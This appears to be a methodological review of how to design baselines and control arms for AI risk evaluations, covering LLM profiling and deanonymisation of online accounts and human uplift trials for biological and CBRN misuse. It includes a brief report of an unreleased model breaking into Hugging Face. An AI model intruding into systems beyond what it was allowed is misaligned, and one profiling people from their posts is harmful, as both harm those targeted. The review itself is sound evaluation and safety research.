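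Du and colleagues also profiled 250 very active Reddit users and checked 1,000 of the inferred attributes. Two of the researchers judged that all the attributes to which AutoProfiler had assigned a confidence of at least 4 out of 5 were correct, and 98% of its output met that threshold. But they were assessing answers AutoProfiler had already given, and people tend to accept a plausible answer more readily than they would arrive at it themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the Reddit data have no ground truth.

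### What people expect a model to infer

A model's inferences can do more harm if people don't expect them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short texts from SynthPAI and asked them how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Their estimates were only a little better than chance.

Participants got half of the credit for spotting the one attribute that SynthPAI lists as inferable and half for ruling out the other seven. Answering "likely" for all eight, or "unlikely" for all eight, would score 0.5. But a missing label means only that SynthPAI's labellers did not record that attribute, so a participant who thinks a model could guess the author's sex from a text about cars may be right and still lose credit.

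Participants predicted what a model could do and did not try to infer the attributes themselves, so the result is also not a human baseline for attribute inference. Asking them to guess the author's age or occupation would have provided one with little extra effort.

Participants then rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, and succeeded 28% of the time. They did better than Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, and worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy but the least effective, while making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. Measuring how often the model gets the attribute right with no text would add a baseline that helps to interpret the 28%, because a model can guess someone's sex correctly half of the time even when a rewrite removes every clue.

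### Cheaper and faster than what?

The headline claim that GPT-4 is 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster comes from a comparison with human labellers in Staab and colleagues' study. Two people spent 112 hours labelling the 520 profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

GPT-4 was so fast partly because eight requests ran at once. Run one at a time, they would have taken about 3.7 hours, which is 30 times faster than a person. The people also did extra work, rating the certainty and difficulty of every label. GPT-4 still cost far less, at roughly four cents per profile compared with more than four dollars for a person, and prices have fallen since.

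Du and colleagues estimate that AutoProfiler profiles a Twitter user in about 30 seconds for $0.59, compared with an hour and $30 for one of the researchers. A single agent took 7 seconds and cost $0.23, but its profiles were less useful for identifying people.

Neither study compares the cost of using a language model with that of simple software. Once trained, a word-count classifier can process thousands of profiles in seconds on a laptop. Language models need no extra training for the task. This matters for judging danger because people can apply a cheap, ready-made method to everyone.

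### Putting a name to an account

Knowing that someone is a married nurse in her forties does not identify her. The two main ways to identify someone from text are comparing writing styles and comparing facts.

*Authorship attribution* uses style to identify which of several known authors wrote a text. Its standard baseline counts n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive characters or words. These counts capture spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases, and have long been hard to beat. Anyone who claims that a language model recognises authors should run an n-gram program on the same texts. Preferably, each author should have written on several topics, so that neither method can identify authors by their subject matter.

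One well-known example lacks a baseline. An early version of GPT-4 correctly named the author of a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. But this is a single success with a writer who has published a great deal online, and it doesn't show how often the model would name the same writer for comments by other people.

Du and colleagues masked names, places, organisations and numbers in celebrities' tweets, had AutoProfiler infer a profile from the remaining text, and asked GPT-4 to name the person. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time with AutoProfiler's profiles and 72% of the time with profiles written by a single agent. However, a manual check found that the masking tool had missed 10% of organisation names, and one remaining team name could identify a footballer. The test also used celebrities, the people about whom language models have the most information. The researchers could have asked GPT-4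 to name each celebrity directly from the masked tweets, to see whether the profiles helped.

To test the methods on ordinary people, the researchers took ten Reddit users and searched LinkedIn for members who matched the facts each method had inferred. This test had a good set of baselines, including a classical one, the commercial program. The numbers below are averages over the ten users.

| Source of the facts | Matching LinkedIn members |
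|---|---|
| Commercial program | 493 |
| Single prompt, first method | 65 |
| Single prompt, second method | 60 |
| AutoProfiler | 3.3 |

AutoProfiler left about 150 times fewer candidates than the commercial program and 18 times fewer than the better single prompt. For one user, only one candidate remained, and that person's age and language also matched.

A short list of candidates helps someone unmask an account only if it includes the right person, and the researchers did not establish that it did. Inferring the wrong employer shortens the list just as much as inferring the right one. The researchers also chose the ten users because AutoProfiler had inferred especially identifying facts about them, which favours AutoProfiler over the other methods. In a wider sample, the average list ranged from 10 candidates for users with more than 800 comments to 88 for those with fewer than 300.

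Researchers could easily add a blind baseline by searching LinkedIn, for each Reddit user, with a random person's location, occupation, education and gender. If those searches also returned three or four members, the short lists would show only that four specific facts rarely occur together.

SynthPAI includes the true profiles of its 300 users, so identifications can be checked. Du and colleagues compared each inferred profile with all 300 true ones and ranked them by how many attributes differed, with the fewest first. The correct person ranked first for 66% of users with fewer than 15 comments and 88% of those with more than 25. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time.

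Occupation alone provides a much stronger baseline. The 300 profiles contain about 190 different occupations, ignoring capitalization, so someone who knew only a user's occupation and picked at random among the people who share it would be right about 63% of the time. For users with few comments, AutoProfiler hardly improved on that, though it had to infer the occupation first. For users with many comments, its margin is about 0.68.

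Even that margin might not carry over to real accounts. A combination of facts that fits one person in 300 is enough to identify someone in SynthPAI, but more than three million of LinkedIn's billion members would share it. A convincing test would use real accounts, with their owners' consent, and include some whose owners are not among the candidates. Researchers could then report the share of accounts each method identifies correctly at a low, fixed rate of wrong identifications.

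## What control groups in uplift trials have shown

In 2023, Soice and others ran a classroom exercise at MIT in which people without scientific training questioned chatbots about biological threats. Within an hour, the chatbots had identified candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested how to acquire them, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The answers were alarming, but the exercise had no control arm, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

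A group with only a search engine might have found the same information in an hour or never found it. The chatbots' answers would be the same in either case, so nobody can tell from them whether the chatbots provided any uplift.

### The first controlled studies

In one of the first controlled studies, published in 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's study of the same year had 100 participants. Chan and colleagues describe its result as at most a mild and non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4 compared with the internet alone.

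Neither result shows that the models were useless. Showing that would require an equivalence test, and 15 teams are far too few to rule out a meaningful gain.

In trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group's and had substantially fewer errors that would make them fail.

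Anthropic contrasts this with the earlier null result and attributes the difference to improvements in models between 2023 and 2025. That is plausible, but each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), so one or two able participants could shift a group's average. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies on the institute's list with such a trial.

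### Novices with several models at once

Zhang and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and access to language models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer design or coding task, either with or without models. Those with access could consult several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

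Accuracy was about 5% among the controls and over 17% among novices with models. That is about a three-and-a-half-fold rise, though novices with models still got most answers wrong. The headline result is reported as 4.16 times the accuracy of the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

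The gains were large enough that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical laboratory problem-solving, controls scored 5.1%, novices with models 27.7% and experts 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use language models, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model could replace an expert who also has one.

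Models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, novices with models scored 42.2% and models alone scored 60.5%. A novice who copied the model's answers would have done better on both. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The trial may therefore underestimate what the same models could do for more skilled users.

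The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add most on open-ended tasks. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

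The advantage disappeared on a long virology design task, where controls scored 0.582 and participants with models scored 0.534. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to read information rather than search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the tie. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have been in finding the right information, and a control group that already has it is a much stronger baseline.

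But in this task, the researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to answer. To test the explanation properly, researchers would randomize who gets the paper as well as who gets the models.

The written test results come from ten people, a small group to generalise from however many questions each answered. If the multiple-choice questions contain the kind of shortcut that blind baselines detect, novices can benefit from a model's good guesses. The trial is strong evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, but it had no practical component, so it can't show whether the same people could carry out the work.

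### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work directly. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

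Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

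The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Other measures favoured the models slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). Excluding people who dropped out can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, but the two arms lost almost the same number, 13 and 12. The result calls for caution mainly because no other task showed a significant difference.

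Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the share of participants who got that far was larger in the group with language models. They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

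Participants' impressions would have been a poor guide to these results. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The laboratory trial and the trial by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models, so older technology can't explain why only one found a large gain. Their tasks were very different, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift estimates directly across such studies. The headline figures are also on different scales, since 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates.

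### When almost everyone fails

A *floor effect* occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, which leaves too few successes to compare. In both groups, far fewer participants completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had planned for (18.8% of controls and 40.4% of participants with models) or than experts and professional-level forecasters had predicted (12% and 27%).

Five of the 76 controls succeeded. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level in the researchers' one-sided test, 13 of the 77 participants with models would have had to succeed, more than two and a half times the control rate. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more participants with models had succeeded, their arm would have had a higher success rate than the control arm.

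Long workflows tend to produce floor effects because the chances of completing each step multiply. If a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. If a model raises each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5%. This would nearly double the number of people who finish, but a trial of this size would probably miss the difference.

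Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that differences were easier to detect on single tasks, where success rates were closer to 50%. But success on single tasks is less direct evidence about whether anyone could complete the whole workflow. Researchers who expect a floor effect can therefore record both single-task and whole-workflow success, as Hong and colleagues did.

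The control arm was informative even though the main comparison was not. More than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at the cell culture task, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. In a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), a co-author writes that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement, and argues that the trial gives later studies a baseline. The co-author also reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.

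The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Respondents also predicted that fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasts are judgements, but the trial gave respondents a shared measurement to base them on.

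### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

If novices failed in the laboratory because they lacked practical skill, better models may not help them much. Newer models might help more if the novices failed because the models gave them bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It looks closely at one core task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them before starting the practical work.

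In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 participants with access to models requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed it. Since they apparently knew what to do, the low success rate suggests a lack of practical skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

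Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistakes by the models may explain part of the low uplift. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers in this task, the one where controls had a slightly higher completion rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse.

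If the 31 people with unworkable plans had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have completed the task, raising the total from 12 to 25. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work.

The analysis weakens the argument that practical skill was the only barrier, but it doesn't measure the uplift from newer models. It concerns participants who had models, while controls had to make the same choices without them. Better advice also helps only if novices ask for it, recognise it and follow it. Testing whether they do will require another trial with a control arm.

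### When almost everyone succeeds

A *ceiling effect* is the opposite problem, in which the control group does so well that a model has little room to improve on it. If 80% of controls succeed, the success rate with a model can be at most 1.25 times as high.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first day of the three-day procedure, all five participants with the model succeeded, but so did four of the five controls, so the model group could have outperformed them by at most one participant.

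Over the full three days, one control and three of the five participants with the model succeeded on their first attempt. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.26 in a one-sided exact test). With one success among the controls, the result would have been significant only if all five participants with the model had succeeded. After a second attempt, four of the five participants with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the control total at that point as three but describes only two successes.

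Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, since people without the model could mostly complete it. But staff had also helped participants who got stuck, which may have raised the control group's score. When experts help people in both groups, they can hide the difference the trial is meant to measure.

Anthropic got a similar result in a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

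What a null result means therefore depends on the control group's score. If nearly all controls fail, the model may still provide uplift that the trial was too small to detect. If nearly all succeed, the model isn't needed for that task, but this is hardly reassuring when the task is a step towards something dangerous. Anthropic took its pilot as a hint that lack of hands-on experience may hold novices back less than many had suggested.

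Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. They also argue that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of formal significance tests, because people vary so much and the outcomes are hard to measure. Hong and colleagues' trouble with 153 participants lends this some support. But without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader of the Los Alamos results might take three successes against one as evidence that the model tripled the success rate.

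### Starting from nothing and improving a plan

Someone planning an attack might use a model from the beginning or bring it a plan that already exists. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, measured the two kinds of help separately in a trial with about 530 participants. All were non-experts, and most had taken at least one relevant college course. They wrote plans for a fictional attacker in one of four domains, using a frontier model that had not yet been released. In each domain, the researchers divided them into three groups of 35 to 49 people:

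- Group A wrote a plan on the first day with a search engine and revised it on the second day with the model.
- Group B wrote a plan with a search engine and did not return.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

Comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B measures *generative uplift*, or help in making a plan from scratch. Comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans measures *revisionist uplift*, or help in improving an existing plan.

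At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if, for both kinds of help, some score improved by at least 10% of its range and the improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD.

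| Domain | Model's help rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, at rates well above the researchers' 10% threshold. It did so almost equally often in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift. Someone who had read only the model's answers could not have predicted that difference.

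"No material uplift" means that the results did not meet a strict rule, and some uplift may still have occurred. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans by an amount close to the threshold, but did not improve their technical side. A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing, but not those who already had a plan, would also not meet the rule. The two comparisons did differ in at least one domain, where they showed significant changes in opposite directions.

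The comparison for revisionist uplift has a flaw in the opposite direction, because group A had an extra day as well as the model, and people may improve a plan simply by returning to it. If group B had also spent an extra day revising its plans with a search engine, the researchers could have subtracted that improvement. The radiological finding doesn't rest on this comparison alone, because the rule also required generative uplift, and both sides had one day in that comparison.

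Before the model's wider release, Amazon updated its content filters and trained it further on the kinds of requests where it had provided uplift. In a retest with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. These results all concern written plans, and the experts could only estimate whether a plan would work.

### Trials with more skilled people and other kinds of attack

People with training may be closer to doing harm than novices, although novices have the most to learn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail, and counted how many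 it contained.

The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of a control group with only the internet, although that group had just six people. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and the Mythos group's average was well above the 1.8 errors below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable.

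Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it. As in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with a model did no better than the model by itself.

In an earlier trial with its own control group, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The participants were also different. Judging whether the newer model was less helpful therefore requires comparing each group with controls who worked under the same conditions, not just comparing the two averages.

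Researchers have also begun to apply the method outside biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) presents a human uplift study commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. The study covers people less skilled than expert security researchers, because little was known about how AI changes the risk from attackers of different skill levels.

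The Mythos Preview system card describes a second "uplift trial", in which ten biologists used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. Expert graders judged how likely each plan was to succeed and how much the model had contributed to it. They found no plan that was likely to succeed and had also benefited greatly from the model. Anthropic reports no control arm for this trial, so the graders could only estimate the model's contribution.

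## Building naive baselines into an uplift trial

The uplift a trial measures depends on which tools the control arm may use. An internet search in 2021 returned web pages, while one in 2026 often returns an answer written by an AI model. Researchers should therefore choose the control arm's tools first, because this determines what question the trial answers.

### What companies compare their models with

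Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to "tools available in 2021". That baseline excludes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example in its test for which dangers to track, which requires that people be unable to cause the harm with existing tools and without frontier AI. For models that speed up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers with their own 2024 baseline.

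OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI made the decision because its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither reason involved biology. In September, OpenAI was still assessing Astra against a cyber threshold worded almost the same as in 2025. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2021 baseline.

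Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but doesn't specify a comparison. The threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic (2026) revised in May to fit the threat better, covers models that a well-resourced team could use to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A control arm could use GPT-4, released in March 2023, under this footnote but not under OpenAI's wording.

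Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the comparison with current models later, once a model has reached a dangerous capability level and Google is deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. One factor is whether other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case Google expects its own release to add little risk. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summarises the capability levels as covering models that could enable attackers with low to medium resources to pose a material risk.

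These thresholds also affect whom to recruit. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example. A trial with people who have never studied science therefore doesn't directly test either threshold. People with some training may succeed more often without the model and may be better at spotting its mistakes.

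### A frozen baseline or today's internet

In a 2024 paper on AI models that anyone can download, Kapoor, Bommasani and others argued for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. Measuring it means comparing a model with existing technology rather than with nothing, but the definition doesn't specify which year's technology counts as existing.

The best argument for a frozen baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, and that each of five successive models raises the success rate by a fifth over its predecessor. The rate reaches 12.4%, two and a half times the original. A company that acts only when a model raises success by half over the previous one would not act on any of the five. A frozen baseline would reveal the change and make results from different years easier to compare.

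If current models are the baseline, three companies with equally capable models and weak safeguards can also each point to the others and argue that their own model adds little risk, although the three together may add a lot. Anthropic gives a related warning about safety measures, saying that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

But a frozen baseline can mislead someone deciding whether to release a particular model. If a free model already gives novices the same help, withholding the new one won't keep that help from them. In the frozen comparison, that help would still count as uplift from the new model.

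A baseline that uses the internet of 2021 is hard to build. Researchers can limit search results by date, but websites update old pages, and nobody can restore the search engine of 2021. A closed library of old documents would leave out the videos that participants in both arms of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found most useful. Participants also bring what they have learned from chatbots since then. If only the group with the model may use today's internet, the measured effect of AI will include any benefit from newer videos, papers and laboratory kits.

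As a practical substitute, researchers can give every arm today's internet with AI tools and AI-written search answers blocked. This keeps everything else equal, though AI wrote some of the remaining web pages. An older model with downloadable weights makes a good second baseline because researchers can store it and run exactly the same version years later, whereas a commercial model becomes unavailable if its developer withdraws it.

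Suppose 10% of people succeed with search alone, 25% with search and an older model, and 30% with search and the new model. The new model's uplift is 20 points over search alone but only five over search with the older model. The first figure is relevant to whether society needs better defences, while the second is relevant to whether this release makes matters worse. A developer that can run only one control arm should usually choose search without AI, because the developer can roughly estimate the gap between two models by testing them without human participants.

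The choice of baseline would matter less if every trial used the same one. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The nine solutions that came out of the interviews include shared conventions for baselines and control groups. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that arise in companies' unpublished trials.

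### Which arms to add

A two-arm trial can show that a model helped but not whether something simpler would have helped as much. The table lists six possible arms.

| Arm | What participants have |
|---|---|
| Search | The internet with AI tools blocked |
| Packet | Search, plus the best public documents on the task |
| Older model | Search, plus a model that anyone can already download |
| New model | Search, plus the model under test |
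| Model alone | No human participant |
| Experts | Search, with the same task and time limit |

Each comparison between two arms answers a different question.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| New model and search | The total help from the new model |
| Older model and search | The help that AI already gives |
| New model and older model | What the new model adds to existing AI |
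| Packet and search | The value of having the right documents at hand |
| New model and packet | Whether the model helps more than a good reading list |
| New model and model alone | What the person adds or gets in the way of |
| New model and experts | Whether novices with the model reach expert level |

The strong naive baseline in an uplift trial is a packet of public documents. A specialist spends a fixed time, such as two days, choosing the documents, and someone else checks that they are enough to complete the task. The specialist's judgement is a form of help, so the packet shows how well a novice could do after an ideal search, not a typical one. For a dangerous task, the packet would also be a hazard, which is one reason to use a harmless stand-in task.

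Comparing the new model with the packet changes two things at once, because the group that gets the model also loses the documents. In a *factorial design*, researchers avoid this by randomly assigning the packet and the model separately, which creates four groups: search only, packet, model, and both. They can then measure how much the model helps people who already have the documents, which Zhang and colleagues' virology design task did not establish.

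A factorial trial uses every participant to estimate both the average effect of the model and that of the packet. Detecting a change in the model's effect caused by the packet takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The model-alone arm is easy to run for written tasks. For laboratory work, researchers need a robot, a simulation or a technician who follows the model's instructions exactly. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated test by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the result. A simulation removes the practical difficulty that stopped many novices, so a good score in one doesn't predict what novices would achieve. Fifty runs are also not equivalent to 50 people, because they describe only one model.

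Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts, so the expert arm provides a reference score rather than an estimate of the effect of expertise.

### How many people

*Power* is the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If *p*₁ is the success rate in the control arm, *p*₂ the rate with the model and *p̄* their average, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

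*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| Control arm | With the model | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 1,209 |
| 6% | 12% | 356 |
| 6% | 18% | 114 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 |
| 50% | 75% | 58 |
| 80% | 90% | 199 |

About 6% of the controls in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes 356 people per arm, or 712 in total. At that trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, a trial of this size would cost about $8.8 million.

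Few uplift studies come near that size. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If a trial splits 110 people into two arms and 6% of the control arm succeeds, it has 80% power only if the model raises the success rate to about 25%.

The easiest way to reduce the number of participants is to have fewer arms. Six arms of 356 would take 2,136 people, so researchers should choose the comparison that matters most and size the trial for it. Other arms can be smaller if the expected difference is large. For example, if 60% of experts succeed, a few dozen experts are enough to show that they do better than novices who succeed 12% of the time.

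Intermediate milestones, like those that Hong and colleagues recorded, help more. Detecting a relative increase of half in the success rate takes 1,209 people per arm when 6% of controls succeed, but only 58 when 50% do. But someone who fails at the first stage never reaches the second, which hides any help the model would have given there. One solution is to give everyone a correct starting point for each stage. The trial then measures uplift at every stage but no longer shows how many people would have finished unaided, so it needs a separate group that works through all the stages without being given these starting points.

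In a *crossover design*, each participant works once with the model and once without it, so each person's ability affects both conditions. For a numerical score, a crossover needs (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms, where *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 125 people in separate arms. If *r* is 0.6, a crossover needs about 25, each of whom does two tasks.

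In a crossover trial, each participant does one task with the model and another without it. People can't unlearn what they learned from the model, so the tasks must differ enough that the first doesn't reveal how to do the second. Half of the participants should start with the model and half without it, and each task should appear equally often in both conditions. Participants may still learn a general method from the model and use it later without the model, which makes the uplift look smaller. Crossovers therefore suit short written tasks better than an eight-week laboratory course.

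Paskov and colleagues also list natural experiments and phased rollouts. An employer that introduces an AI tool one department at a time can compare staff who have the tool with staff who are still waiting for it. This can provide a large sample cheaply. It works for studying office productivity, but no employer has staff who routinely attempt the tasks that worry biosecurity researchers.

A pilot shows whether the task is too hard or too easy. It needs only the control arm, because the aim is to find a task that a moderate share of people can complete without the model. If none of 20 people succeeds, the true rate is probably below 14%, and the researchers should allow more time or simplify the task. A pilot is too small to estimate the rate precisely. If 12 of 30 people succeed, the true rate could be from about 23% to 59%. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use a small two-arm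 pilot to estimate the uplift.

### Keeping the arms apart

If a trial is badly policed, participants in the control arm may use AI without permission, which makes the model being tested look safer than it is. Suppose a model doubles success from 6% to 12%, but a fifth of the controls secretly use an equally good one. The control rate rises to 7.2%, the apparent uplift falls from a factor of 2 to 1.67, and the number of people needed per arm to detect it rises from 356 to 590.

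Supervised sessions on the researchers' own computers make it harder for participants assigned to work without AI to use it anyway. Staff can block AI websites, turn off AI answers in search, collect phones and log what participants open. If a trial lasts for weeks, people can still ask a chatbot at home, so researchers should ask about this at the end and promise that an honest answer won't affect anyone's pay.

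Researchers can also use the logs to check whether people who had the model used it. They should still analyse every participant in their assigned arm, including controls who cheated and participants who ignored the model. People who cheat may be more determined or struggling more than the rest, and removing them would undo the random assignment. Researchers can also estimate the effect on people who followed the rules, as long as they label this as a secondary analysis.

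Participants may also share what they learn with people in other arms. Researchers can limit this by assigning everyone at a laboratory bench to the same arm, but people who work together tend to get similar results, so the trial needs more participants. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of the group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so a trial that would otherwise need 356 people per arm needs about 500.

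*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends addressing both problems by monitoring compliance and randomising in units that match how participants influence one another. Its 33 guidelines combine established practice from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering with additions for AI. They are a proposal from a 2026 workshop, and the field has not yet agreed on a standard.

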